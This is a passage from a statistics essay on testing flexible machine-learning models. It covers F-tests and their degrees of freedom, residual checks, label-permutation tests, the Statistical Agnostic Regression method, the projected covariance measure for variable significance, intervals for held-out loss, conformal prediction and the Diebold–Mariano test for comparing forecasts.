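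Hauenstein and colleagues estimated degrees of freedom near zero for random forests and attributed this to the forests' own randomness hiding the effect of the nudges. A true value of zero would mean that a forest's training error isn't too low. They concluded that cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data, takes less computation and is more robust. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) also reports that the effective degrees of freedom of tree ensembles do not always track their prediction error. I don't expect a better estimate to make the F-test valid, because if the model isn't a fixed projection of the outcomes, the ratio doesn't follow an F distribution with any degrees of freedom.

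### Comparing the predictors with white noise

The F-test's p-value can be interpreted without any assumptions about the errors. In *Connecting Model-Based and Model-Free Approaches to Linear Least Squares Regression*, Dümbgen and Davies (2023) treat the outcomes and predictors as fixed numbers. They consider replacing the predictors under test with white noise, meaning columns of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, and refitting the regression. The ordinary F-test p-value is exactly the probability that the noise leaves a residual sum of squares at least as small as the real predictors did.

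In the example with 100 cases, five columns of white noise would reach an *R*² of 0.12 or more about 3% of the time. This holds even if the outcomes are skewed, unequally variable or dependent, because the calculation treats the outcomes as fixed.

The proof relies on the fact that, in least squares, F depends only on the angle between the list of outcomes and the subspace that the predictors span. In the classical version the predictors are fixed and normal errors point the outcomes in a random direction, whereas in the new version the outcomes are fixed and the white noise spans a random subspace. The angle has the same distribution either way.

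The same idea covers a search in which a researcher tries many subsets of predictors and keeps the largest F. In Dümbgen and Davies's framework, the researcher compares that F with the largest F from the same search after a random rotation of all the predictors. This gives a valid p-value for the whole search, but the researcher has to simulate it because the F table no longer applies.

This makes the p-value valid as a description of one dataset, but it doesn't show that the slopes would be similar in another sample, or how accurate the predictions would be on new cases. White noise can also be too easy to beat. A predictor that rises steadily over time will fit any outcome that also rises over time much better than white noise would, even if the two are unrelated. In the hospital example with every patient entered four times, the p-value of 0.001 is correct for white noise, but it is useless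 as evidence because the real predictors repeat whenever the outcomes do, and white noise doesn't.

It also does not make the F formula valid for flexible models. A researcher can replace the inputs of any model with white noise and refit it, but has to find the distribution by simulation. The one-nearest-neighbour model would again have training residuals of zero, so noise would fit as well as the real inputs every time and the p-value would be 1. That result is not misleading, as an infinite F would be, but the test could never detect anything.

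### Held-out residuals in the same formula

Held-out residuals avoid overfitting, but the F formula does not apply to them either. The variation in the outcomes splits exactly into explained and residual parts only for the cases used to fit the model by least squares. On new cases, the spread of the predictions does not measure their accuracy. Suppose a model's predictions for 100 new cases are random guesses with the same mean and variance (σ²) as the outcomes. The "explained" sum is about 100σ² and the residual sum is about 200σ². With *P* set to 5, F is (100/5) / (200/94) = 9.4, and the p-value for this worthless model is below one in a million.

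Gorriz, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Agnostic Regression*, tried F-tests on the cross-validated residuals of support vector regressions, which fit a linear model with a different loss function. The tests seemed more sensitive than ordinary regression when a relationship was weak. On simulated data with no relationship, though, they gave too many false positives, so at least some of the extra sensitivity was not real. (Gorriz and colleagues' own alternative tests for a linear relationship using a worst-case bound on the error.)

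Another shortcut is to divide one model's mean squared error by another's and look the ratio up in an F table. This is valid when the two sets of errors are independent and normal with mean zero, but two models tested on the same cases make correlated errors, which the Morgan–Pitman test is designed to handle. The 5×2 cross-validation F-test uses the F distribution as an approximation for differences between scores and does not split up the variation in the outcomes.

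### What residual checks can show

Analysts often test residuals for normality, autocorrelation (correlation between neighbouring cases) and unequal variance. In May 2026 a user of the R-help mailing list asked how valid such tests are, given that residuals come from a fitted model and are not raw data. Newmiller (2026), in *Applying statistical test on model residuals*, replied that this was "probably something some statisticians are still researching".

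The worry is justified for training residuals, because fitting changes them. In the five-neighbour example, with separate groups of five, independent noise produces residuals with a correlation of −0.25 within each group. If the cases are in a suitable order, an autocorrelation test could detect this correlation even though the original errors are independent. Fitting can also hide problems. Buja and colleagues cite a result of Mammen's implying that, in linear models with many predictors, the residuals tend to look normal whatever the distribution of the true errors. One-nearest-neighbour residuals are all exactly zero, so they contain no information about the errors.

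It is better to run a normality test on held-out residuals, where it can show that a prediction interval based on the normal distribution will be too narrow or too wide in places. Non-normal residuals don't mean the model is bad, since a model can predict very well and still make a few large errors. Passing the test doesn't make the classical F-test valid, because the degrees of freedom are wrong even if the errors are normal.

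Autocorrelation in held-out residuals, for example from one day to the next, has two common causes. The model may have missed a pattern such as a seasonal rise, or the outcomes may share disturbances that no available input could predict. In both cases the simple standard error, which divides by √*n*, is wrong, and it is usually too small if the correlation is positive. A non-significant result is only weak evidence that the residuals are independent, because the test may check only one-day gaps when the dependence is weekly or between patients from the same hospital.

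The Breusch–Pagan test is used to check whether the residuals have unequal variance. The analyst squares the residuals, regresses the squares on the predictors, and multiplies the *R*² of that regression by *N*. If the variance is constant, the result roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with *P* degrees of freedom. With 100 cases and five predictors, the 5% cut-off is 11.07, so the analyst rejects constant variance if the predictors explain more than about 11% of the variation in the squared residuals.

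Gorriz and colleagues applied the test to simulated data in which the errors grew with age. On average, the test detected this pattern at smaller sample sizes with residuals from their own method than with those from ordinary regression. A significant result means that one margin of error for all ages would be misleading, but it has more than one possible cause. If the model fits badly at high ages, the squared residuals will be large there even when the noise is constant. The test can also miss unequal variance that doesn't follow a straight line, for example when errors are equally large for the young and the old but small in between.

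With 100,000 cases, any of these checks will detect departures too small to matter, and with 20 cases they will miss serious ones. Buja and colleagues also warn against revising a model until its residuals look clean, because the revisions invalidate both the later tests and the residual checks. They still think analysts should always run diagnostics, but point out that some failures leave the usual standard errors correct.

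A straightforward way to use an F-test on the residuals of a random forest or neural network is to train the model, keep it fixed, calculate its residuals on independent held-out cases, and then fit a new linear regression of those residuals on the same inputs. Since the model was not trained on these cases, its flexibility uses up no degrees of freedom, and only the new regression's predictors count. If that regression has five inputs, 100 cases and an *R*² of 0.12, F is 2.56 and the p-value is about 0.03, as before. The researcher should use the robust version of the test if the size of the errors varies. A significant result indicates a shortcoming in the model, because its errors are partly predictable from inputs it already had.

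## Testing whether a model has found any signal

In linear regression, the F-test checks whether the predictors as a group have any relation to the outcome and, in its nested form, whether some of them add anything to the rest. A researcher with a random forest or a neural network may want to know the same things. The researcher can check for any relation by shuffling the outcomes and retraining the model, which requires very few assumptions. Checking whether one predictor adds anything to the rest is much harder, because no useful test can do it without assumptions about the data.

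### Shuffling the labels

Suppose that a researcher has one blood-cell image from each of 200 patients, half of them infected, and a classifier with a cross-validated accuracy of 61%. Could the same method have reached 61% if the labels had nothing to do with the images? A label-permutation test answers this by experiment:

1. Run the whole procedure on the real labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the patients and leave the images as they are. This breaks any link between the two but keeps the number of infected patients the same.
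3. Run the whole procedure again on the shuffled labels, including the training, and record the new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as good as the real one, and calculate

*p* = (count + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1).

If 12 of the 999 shuffled runs reach 61% or more, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

The null hypothesis in *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) is that the features and the labels are independent. If so, the real labels are one more random arrangement, and the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 13 in 1,000 chance of being in the top 13. This argument doesn't require normal errors, degrees of freedom or a large sample, so it works for any model and any score. Ties between scores can only make the p-value larger.

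The added 1 counts the real arrangement. Without it, a real score that beat all 999 shuffled ones would give a p-value of zero, which can't be right because the real arrangement could itself have come up by chance. Phipson and Smyth made this point in the title of their 2010 paper, "Permutation p-values should never be zero", which *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) cites.

The formula in *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) doesn't add 1 because it covers every possible arrangement of the labels, including the real one. The smallest possible p-value is then 1 divided by the number of arrangements, which can be a serious limit in small studies. With six patients, three of them infected, there are only 20 arrangements. Swapping the infected and uninfected labels normally gives the same accuracy, so at least two of the 20 arrangements will share the highest accuracy and the p-value can't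 go below 0.1, however good the classifier is.

Nineteen random shuffles are enough to reach a p-value of 0.05, but the result then depends a lot on which shuffles came up. With 999 shuffles, a p-value that would settle at 0.013 in the long run has a standard error of about 0.004. The main drawback is computing time. Ten-fold cross-validation with 999 shuffles takes 9,990 extra training runs, which would last more than a year at one hour each, run one at a time. *Deep Learning in current Neuroimaging* (2021) describes a study that used 100 shuffles with ten folds each. The researchers accepted a conservative test because the usual normal approximations tend to be poor when there are many variables and few cases.

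### Why the whole procedure must be rerun

A version that needs less compute keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the test labels. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains that this checks whether that particular classifier does better than chance, whereas retraining on shuffled labels checks whether the method can learn any classifier that does. *The Classification Permutation Test* (2016) accordingly defines its test statistic as a function that includes both training the classifier and measuring its accuracy.

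Shuffling the test labels without refitting the model is valid if those labels had no influence on the model, but it can be badly misleading if they did. Suppose a researcher has 5,000 gene measurements for each of 50 patients, picks the 20 genes most correlated with the diagnosis across all 50, and then cross-validates a classifier on those 20. Even if every gene is pure noise, the accuracy can easily exceed 90%, because the held-out patients helped to determine which genes were chosen. If the researcher shuffles the labels after choosing the genes, the shuffled scores will be near 50% and the p-value will be about 0.001. If the researcher instead chooses the genes again after each shuffle, the shuffled scores will also be above 90%, and the p-value will correctly give no evidence of signal. The researcher therefore has to repeat every step that used the real labels on each shuffled set,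 including tuning and picking the best of several seeds or models.

The shuffling must also preserve any dependence between cases. If the data contain four nearly identical scans of each patient, a flexible model can recognize a patient from the training data and repeat the diagnosis, even if the scans carry no information about the disease. Shuffling the labels of individual scans removes this advantage because a patient's scans no longer share a label, so the real score looks impressive next to the shuffled scores. The researcher should instead shuffle labels between patients, keeping the same label on all of a patient's scans, much as *Beyond Perfect Scores* shuffles labels between groups of cases. Unrestricted shuffling is also wrong for daily data because it would destroy any trend in the outcomes.

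A small p-value is evidence of some relation between features and labels, but the relation may be of no interest. If a hospital photographed infected cells with a newer microscope, the classifier may have learned to recognize the microscope.

### Comparing the model with a constant

A simpler check, which needs no retraining, compares the model's errors on held-out data with those of a constant prediction, such as the average outcome in the training data. For each held-out case, the researcher subtracts the model's squared error from the constant's, then divides the average difference by its standard error. Suppose the constant has a mean squared error of 100 on 400 held-out houses and the model has 94. If the differences have a standard deviation of 40, their average has a standard error of 40/√400 = 2. The average difference of 6 is therefore three standard errors above zero, which gives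 a one-sided p-value of about 0.001.

For a classifier, the constant prediction is the most common class. If 90% of cells are healthy, calling every cell healthy gives 90% accuracy, so a model with 89% accuracy does worse than the constant prediction, even though it is far above 50%.

A model can pass the permutation test and still predict less accurately than the constant. Suppose the outcomes have a variance of 1, of which 0.95 is noise, and a researcher uses the one-nearest-neighbour model. Its error on a new case combines the noise in that case with the noise in the neighbour, so with plenty of data its mean squared error is about 1.9. On shuffled outcomes it would be about 2.0. With 10,000 held-out cases, a permutation test could well detect this gap, which reflects a real but weak relation in the data. But the constant has a mean squared error of only 1.0. Anyone who plans to use the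 model's predictions should therefore compare them with the constant first. A worse result than the constant's isn't evidence that the features are useless, since a smoother model might still do better.

### Statistical Agnostic Regression

Gorriz and colleagues designed Statistical Agnostic Regression (SAR) to do the F-test's first job without its assumptions and without held-out data. Their method fits a linear support vector regression to all the cases and calculates the average training loss, *R*ₙ, also called the empirical risk. Since training loss is too low, SAR adds a safety margin Δ from statistical learning theory, which studies how far the training loss can fall below the expected loss on new cases. It then compares the total with γ, the expected loss when all slopes are zero, and reports a linear relationship if

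*R*ₙ + Δ < γ.

For squared loss and outcomes measured from their average, γ is the average squared outcome. If γ is 1 and the training loss is 0.70, adding a margin of 0.20 gives 0.90, which is below γ, so the result is significant. With a margin of 0.35, the total is 1.05 and the result is not significant.

The margin is the smallest value, over a list of *k* settings of a constant λ between 1/2 and 10, of

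[*R*ₙ + (2λ²*L*/*N*)(*D* + ln(*k*/η))] / (2λ − 1).

Here *N* is the number of cases, *L* is a cap on the loss for any one case, *D* grows with the squared size of the weights, and η is the permitted probability that the bound is wrong. (The Gorriz and colleagues preprint prints the logarithm outside the division by *N*. This looks like a misplaced bracket, because the standard bound has it inside.)

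The formula limits what SAR can detect, even with unlimited data, because λ can't exceed 10 and the margin is therefore at least *R*ₙ/19. Under squared loss, the training loss must be at least 5% below γ, which means an *R*² above 0.05 (a correlation above about 0.22). SAR will never detect a weaker relationship, whereas an ordinary F-test needs only about 400 cases for a sample correlation of 0.1 to be significant.

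The simulations show a larger loss of power. Gorriz and colleagues generated pairs of normal variables, with 10 to 300 cases, and varied the strength of the relationship. When the variables were unrelated, SAR avoided the false positives that F-tests on cross-validated residuals produced, but it also detected no relationship below a "correlation level" of about 0.37. This level measures how much they squeezed a round cloud of points in one direction, and a level of 0.37 gives an ordinary correlation of at most 0.43. A sample correlation of 0.43 is significant in an F-test with 22 cases.

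Gorriz and colleagues then made the data non-normal by deleting clusters of points. On average over 100 simulated samples, at a level of 0.37, the other methods found a relationship from about 120 cases, but SAR never did. At 0.63, SAR needed about 50 cases. Gorriz and colleagues describe SAR's result at 0.37 as robustness. I think SAR more likely missed a relationship, since the points came from a correlated cloud, although deleting clusters may have changed the correlation. With real data on Alzheimer's disease, SAR needed more than 200 people to find a linear relationship between brain-scan features and a cognitive score, while the F-test found one with far fewer.

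With more predictors, SAR had the opposite problem. In data on cancer deaths in US counties, it indicated a linear relationship between the death rate and six predictors using only 10 counties. On average, six useless predictors would explain two thirds (6/9) of the variation among 10 cases, so this is weak evidence. Gorriz and colleagues also doubted this result and repeated the analysis on unrelated variables. They found that the bound was too optimistic with several predictors and fewer than 100 cases, and recommend stricter bounds in that situation.

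Another weakness is the probability level. The figures use η = 0.5, so the theory guarantees only that the bound holds at least half the time. If a researcher rejects the null hypothesis whenever the corrected loss is below γ, this guarantee allows a false positive rate of up to 50%. The rate was much lower in the simulations with one predictor because the bound is loose, but the theory doesn't guarantee a lower rate in other settings. Setting η to 0.05 would give the usual 5% limit, but it would also add about 2.3 to the logarithm and make the test even less sensitive.

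SAR also comes with a p-value, which Gorriz and colleagues describe as an extension of the permutation test:

*p* = (number of resampled risks at or above γ) / (number of resamples + 1).

An ordinary permutation p-value counts the shuffled datasets whose loss is as low as the real loss or lower, and adds 1. The SAR formula doesn't use the real loss. If the resamples have shuffled outcomes, nearly all of them will have a corrected loss above γ, and *p* will be close to 1 whatever the real data look like. The formula makes more sense if the resamples keep each outcome with its own predictors, as in the bootstrap, because *p* is then roughly the share of resamples in which SAR fails to find a relationship. That is a reasonable measure of stability, but nothing ensures that it falls below 0.05 only 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true.

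Anyone who implements SAR with absolute loss should also check the threshold, because the preprint's formula for it is wrong. For outcomes spread evenly between −*b* and *b* and predictions between −*a* and *a*, the preprint gives an expected loss of *a*²/(6*b*). That goes to zero as the predictions become flat, which would make the threshold impossible to beat. The correct value is *b*/2 + *a*²/(6*b*), which approaches *b*/2, as the preprint's own text states it should.

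SAR is agnostic about the distribution of the data, but its bound covers only linear functions. It therefore cannot detect that *y* equals *x*² when *x* is spread evenly around zero, and it does not apply to a random forest. Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues later got around this limit in part in *Latent Space Projections and Atlases* (2025). They trained a neural network to compress 818 brain scans without using the diagnoses, and then fitted linear classifiers to the compressed scans. The same kind of bound can apply there because only the linear step used the diagnoses. They suggest adding permutation tests to get ordinary p-values. The group had already combined a worst-case bound with cross-validation for classifiers in *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024).

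Gorriz and colleagues' published abstract still describes SAR's control of false positives as excellent. According to Biotech Spain, the final version is in the 2026 volume of the *Journal of Advanced Research*, and *NeuroImage* has accepted an application to Alzheimer's disease. There don't seem to be any published replies or independent replications yet. For now, a label-permutation test is usually the better choice, because it has a known false positive rate at any sample size and works with any model.

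### Why testing one predictor is harder

Suppose that a model predicts house prices (*Y*) from the floor area (*Z*) and the number of rooms (*X*), and a researcher wants to know whether the number of rooms adds anything. The null hypothesis is

E(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) = E(*Y* | *Z*),

which means that among houses with the same floor area, the average price doesn't depend on the number of rooms. Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*, call this conditional mean independence. It is equivalent to saying that even the best possible model would have the same mean squared error without *X*.

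Shuffling the room counts and retraining the model can make the number of rooms look useful even if buyers care only about floor area. Larger houses have more rooms, and shuffling breaks that link as well as any link between rooms and price. If the model has learned the effect of floor area imperfectly, the real room counts can improve its predictions by standing in for floor area, while shuffled counts can't.

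No choice of test removes this problem entirely. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) studied the related hypothesis that *X* and *Y* are independent given *Z*, where *Z* is continuous. They proved that if a test has a false positive rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, its power is at most 5% against every alternative. A researcher could get at least as much power by ignoring the data and rejecting the null hypothesis at random 5% of the time. The result holds at any sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

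To see why, suppose that the number of rooms does affect the price, and that we change each floor area very slightly so that its digits from the tenth decimal place onwards encode the number of rooms. Anyone who knows the exact floor area now knows the number of rooms, so *X* can't add any information about the price to *Z*, and the null hypothesis is true. But the altered data are practically indistinguishable from the original data, so a test that rarely rejects the null hypothesis on the altered data must also rarely reject it on the original data.

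This can't happen if *Z* has only a few values. With two types of house, the researcher can shuffle the room numbers within each type and combine the results. Lundborg and colleagues note that the impossibility result also applies to conditional mean independence, so for a test to be useful, the researcher has to exclude some null distributions, usually by assuming that the relationships with *Z* are smooth or simple enough for a machine-learning model to learn them well.

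Shah and Peters's own test, the generalised covariance measure, relies on an assumption of this kind. The researcher predicts *Y* from *Z* and *X* from *Z*, then checks whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. The test is valid in large samples if the product of the mean squared errors in estimating the averages of *Y* and *X* given *Z* shrinks faster than 1/*n*, so each error can shrink fairly slowly. The test can miss relationships that produce no correlation. If *Y* is *X*² plus noise and *X* is spread symmetrically around zero, *Y* depends on *X*, but their covariance is zero.

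### The projected covariance measure

Lundborg and colleagues solve this by first using part of the data to learn what kind of relationship to look for. Their test, the projected covariance measure (PCM), splits the cases into two halves. On one half, the researcher

1. trains a model *g* to predict *Y* from *X* and *Z*;
2. trains another model to predict the output of *g* from *Z* alone, and subtracts its predictions from *g*. The difference, *h*, is an estimate of what *X* adds for each case;
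3. checks the sign of *h* and reverses it if *h* points the wrong way on this half of the data;
4. estimates how noisy *Y* is for different values of *X* and *Z*, and divides *h* by that variance, so that noisy cases count for less. The result is called *f*.

On the other half, the researcher

5. predicts *Y* from *Z* alone and keeps the residuals;
6. predicts *f* from *Z* alone and keeps those residuals too;
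7. multiplies the two residuals for each case to get *L*, and calculates

*T* = √*n* × (average of *L*) / (standard deviation of *L*),

where *n* is the number of cases in this half. The result is significant at the 5% level if *T* is above 1.645, the usual one-sided cut-off for a normal distribution.

If *X* adds nothing, the part of *Y* that *Z* can't predict averages zero for any given values of *X* and *Z*. It is therefore uncorrelated with every function of *X* and *Z*, including *f*, and the products average about zero. If *X* adds something, the true *h* is the average of that leftover part for given values of *X* and *Z*. The product of the leftover part and *h* then has the same average as *h*², which is positive. This average, τ, is also the amount by which *X* could reduce the mean squared error.

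In the example where *Y* is *X*² plus noise, let *X* and the noise be standard normal and *Z* irrelevant. A model trained on the first half should estimate *h* as roughly *X*² − 1. The products then have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of about 7.6, so 100 cases in the other half give a typical *T* of 2.6. The generalised covariance measure would not detect this dependence, however many cases there were.

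Step 6 protects the test against imperfect models. Without it, any floor-area effect that the price model missed could be correlated with *f* and appear to come from the number of rooms. Step 6 makes the bias depend on the product of two prediction errors, which is much smaller than either error if both models are good. If both are poor, the test can still give false positives.

The result also depends on the random split of the data. Lundborg and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several splits and comparing the average *T* with 1.645. This is usually conservative, because an average varies less than a single result. Their guaranteed cut-off is about 2.06, but they found it too strict in practice.

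They tested the method on simulated data in which *X* and *Y* both followed the same wave-shaped function of *Z* but were otherwise unrelated. With 250 to 1,000 cases, two established tests rejected the true null hypothesis far too often. One was the default p-value from a generalized additive model, which sums a smooth curve for each predictor. The averaged PCM rejected less than 5% of the time, and the single-split version rejected close to 5% of the time in larger samples. In a harder simulation with random forests and 10,000 to 40,000 cases, only the PCM had good power against all three kinds of relationship they tried, though its single-split version gave slightly too many false positives. The averaged version did not.

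Lundborg and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the test is valid with linear regression and with splines (smooth curves made of joined pieces). The evidence for random forests comes from simulations, so a researcher who uses the PCM with a forest should check on held-out cases that the forest predicts both *Y* and *f* from *Z* about as well as other methods do.

### Comparing models with and without the predictor

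Leave-one-covariate-out is easier to explain. The researcher trains the model once with the number of rooms and once without it, then compares their losses on the same held-out houses, as in the comparison with a constant. The result applies to these two trained models. If the number of rooms carries almost the same information as the floor area, removing either one may make little difference, even though removing both would make the predictions much worse. A useless predictor often makes the larger model slightly worse, so the test tends to be conservative. If the larger model doesn't use the predictor, all the differences in loss are zero and there is nothing to test.

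Williamson and colleagues estimate the population quantity τ instead. According to Lundborg and colleagues, when τ is above zero, the 2021 method of Williamson and colleagues gives an estimate that is as precise as possible in large samples, and can provide a confidence interval. Under the null hypothesis that τ is exactly zero, the usual normal approximation fails because the main source of variation in the estimate disappears.

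In 2023 Williamson and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the two mean squared errors on separate halves of the data. The difference then usually has a normal distribution, but not when *Y* is unrelated to both *X* and *Z*. Splitting the data also greatly reduces power, because the two errors no longer share the same cases and their sampling errors don't cancel. If the noise is normal with a variance of 1 and each half has 1,000 cases, τ would have to be about 0.17 for 80% power. In a linear model, an ordinary t-test on all 2,000 cases would need a τ of only about 0.004. Lundborg and colleagues proved that in this linear setting the τ needed by the PCM shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, like the t-test's, while the τ needed by the split comparison shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*.

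The PCM is therefore the better test of whether a predictor matters, but it doesn't estimate how much. With 40,000 houses and typical prediction errors of £20,000, it might detect an effect of the number of rooms even if including it changes the typical prediction by only a few hundred pounds. Once a predictor clearly matters, a confidence interval for τ is more useful than another p-value.

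## Testing the held-out errors of regression models

A model that predicts better than a constant may still make errors too large for its purpose. Once a model is fixed, its losses on independent held-out cases are also independent, so an analyst can treat them like any other independent measurements, whatever the type of model.

### An interval for the average loss

If *n* held-out losses have a standard deviation of *s*, the 95% confidence interval for the model's average loss on all such cases is

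average loss ± 1.96 × *s*/√*n*.

The house-price model that beat the constant had a mean squared error of 94 on 400 held-out houses. If prices are in thousands of pounds and the squared errors have a standard deviation of 133, the standard error is 133/√400 = 6.65 and the interval runs from 81 to 107. Taking square roots gives an RMSE interval of about £9,000 to £10,300.

*Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) points out that with a separate test set, this interval is a simple application of the central limit theorem. The theorem states that averages over many independent cases are close to normal, even if the individual errors are not.

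But squared errors may need a very large test set, because squaring lets a few large errors dominate the average. Suppose a model's squared error is 1 on 98.5% of houses and 400 on the other 1.5%, which are mansions. The true mean squared error is about 7. A test set of 200 houses contains three mansions on average, but about one test set in five contains one or none. If there are none, every squared error is 1 and the 95% confidence interval has zero width. If there is one, the interval ends at 6.9, just below the true value. The interval therefore contains the true value only about 80% of the time.

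The figures of 200 cases and 1.5% come from *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026), which gives insurance claims, financial returns and satellite positioning errors as real examples of the problem. The paper also cites Bahadur and Savage's 1956 proof that, for any method that always produces a finite interval, coverage can be arbitrarily close to zero for some distributions with finite variance. This can happen because, if the mansions were rarer and their errors larger, almost every test set would contain none.

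Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found similar problems when they tested 13 kinds of interval on 19 prediction problems. They drew 500 datasets for most combinations of problem, model and sample size, and used 100,000 extra cases to calculate the true error. Every method did badly under squared error on three of the nine regression problems. Two of these had heavy-tailed outcomes, with extreme values much more common than in a normal distribution, and two had strongly correlated predictors, which made linear regression unstable. The coverage of the interval from a single held-out tenth of the data improved with more data on one problem, but on another it was poor for every model even with 10,000 cases.

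Capping the largest squared errors improved coverage considerably on the worst problem, but it also changes what the interval estimates. Hammouda and colleagues stress that rare extreme cases belong to the population, and an insurer may care about them more than about all the others. If large errors aren't especially harmful, the mean absolute error is a more natural choice and is less sensitive to them.

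Another remedy is to estimate the mean loss differently. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) describes the median-of-means estimator, which divides the losses into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. One enormous loss then affects only one group's average. But the estimate's margin of error depends on the true standard deviation, which is hard to estimate for the same reason as the mean.

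Hammouda and colleagues get a valid interval by assuming a minimum "effective sample size", a share *α* of the *n* cases. The interval's length is proportional to 1/√(*nα*), so assuming a share of 25% makes it twice as long as assuming 100%. In their simulations, this interval kept its coverage on mixtures where the usual t-based interval fell short. But they proved that nobody can learn *α* from the data alone. An analyst can at least check how much of the total loss comes from the largest few cases. If three houses out of 200 account for most of it, the usual interval isn't reliable. A test set with no mansions would pass this check, so it also helps to know what kinds of case are missing.

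### A range for one new outcome

The interval for the average loss gets narrower as the test set grows. It doesn't tell a buyer what one particular house is likely to sell for. That requires a **prediction interval**, a range meant to contain a single future outcome. Split conformal prediction can put one around the output of any regression model:

1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Calculate its absolute residuals on the other part, the *n* calibration cases, and sort them from smallest to largest.
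3. For 90% coverage, take the residual at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With 99 calibration cases, this is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new case, add this residual to the prediction and subtract it from the prediction to get the two ends of the interval.

If the 90th smallest residual is £16,000 and the model predicts £310,000, the interval runs from £294,000 to £326,000. A larger calibration set would make the £16,000 figure more stable but wouldn't shrink it towards zero, because individual houses do sell for that much more or less than the model predicts. The algorithm in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) splits the data in half, though unequal parts also work.

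The proof for 99 calibration cases starts by adding the new house, which makes 100 absolute residuals. If the new house is no different in kind from the others, its residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the house's price exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. Because the argument uses only ranks, it holds for heavy-tailed errors and for bad models, although a bad model will have wide intervals.

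All the ranks are equally likely if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent cases from one population are exchangeable. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) explains that the assumption of exchangeability lets the model's performance on the calibration cases carry over to future ones. The assumption fails if house prices rise after calibration. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) deals with such data by allowing the coverage to fall slightly below its target, by an amount that has to be bounded for the kind of dependence in question.

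The 90% is also an average over all houses. If a tenth of houses are large, the intervals could contain the prices of 95% of the ordinary houses but only 45% of the large ones and still have 90% coverage overall. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee useful intervals with 90% coverage for every type of case without assumptions about the distribution. The 90% is an average over calibration sets too, and with 99 calibration cases, the true coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

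### Comparing two models case by case

Suppose two models, A and B, predict the same 200 held-out outcomes. The analyst can compare them in the same way as a model and a constant, where *d* is A's loss minus B's on each case. If the models are equally accurate, these differences average zero over the whole population. The test statistic is

t = (average *d*) / (*s*/√*n*),

where *s* is now the standard deviation of the differences. If their average is 0.30 and their standard deviation is 2.0, the standard error is 2.0/√200 = 0.141 and t is 2.12. The two-sided p-value is about 0.035, and the 95% confidence interval for A's extra loss runs from 0.02 to 0.58. A is probably worse, but the difference could be tiny.

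The test doesn't use either model's degrees of freedom or require one model to be nested in the other, so it can compare a linear regression with a random forest. The result applies to the two trained models, not to the algorithms that produced them.

Pairing helps because both models tend to do badly on the same cases. If their losses have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and a correlation *r*, the variance of the differences is

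*s*² = *s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r s*₁*s*₂.

With standard deviations of 5 and a correlation of 0.92, the variance of the loss differences is 25 + 25 − 46 = 4, which gives the standard deviation of 2.0 above. Treating the two sets of losses as uncorrelated would give a standard error of 0.5 instead of 0.141, and t would fall to 0.6.

Outliers cancel less well under squared error than under absolute error. If model A misses the price of a mansion by 101 and model B misses it by 100, their absolute errors differ by 1 but their squared errors differ by 201, so this one case could decide the whole comparison.

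### Forecasts over time

Losses from consecutive days are often correlated, and then 200 days contain less information than 200 independent cases. The Diebold–Mariano test, which two economists published in 1995, allows for this by changing the standard error. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), a comparison of forecasts of Canadian inflation and unemployment, gives the formula as

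DM = (average *d*) / √[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + … + 2γₕ₋₁)/*n*].

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γₖ is the covariance between differences *k* periods apart, and *h* is how many periods ahead the models forecast. Each covariance counts twice because the variance of a sum includes every pair of differences in both orders.

Suppose the models forecast two days ahead and neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is 2.0² = 4, so γ₁ is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and the total in the brackets is 4 + 2 × 1.2 = 6.4. The standard error rises to √(6.4/200) = 0.179, the statistic falls from 2.12 to 1.68, and the p-value becomes about 0.095. The 200 correlated days estimate the mean difference about as precisely as 125 independent days would.

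The sum stops at *h* − 1 because *h*-period forecasts overlap only when they are made fewer than *h* periods apart. For example, unexpected news on Wednesday affects the errors of both a two-day forecast made on Monday and one made on Tuesday. For one-day forecasts, the formula has no covariances and reduces to the ordinary paired test. That is reasonable if the loss differences are uncorrelated, but an analyst who finds a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring days should still include their covariance.

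Small samples cause further trouble. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold's 1997 correction multiplies the statistic by

√[(*n* + 1 − 2*h* + *h*(*h* − 1)/*n*)/*n*]

and compares the result with a t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. For 200 two-day forecasts, this factor is 0.99 and hardly matters. For 24 monthly forecasts made a year ahead, it is 0.52, which nearly halves the statistic. The estimated variance can even be negative, because negative covariances can outweigh γ₀. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happens frequently with multi-step forecasts at realistic sample sizes. Coroneo and Iacone (2015), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples*, use different reference distributions, which allow for the error in the variance estimate and keep the false positive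 rate close to its target.

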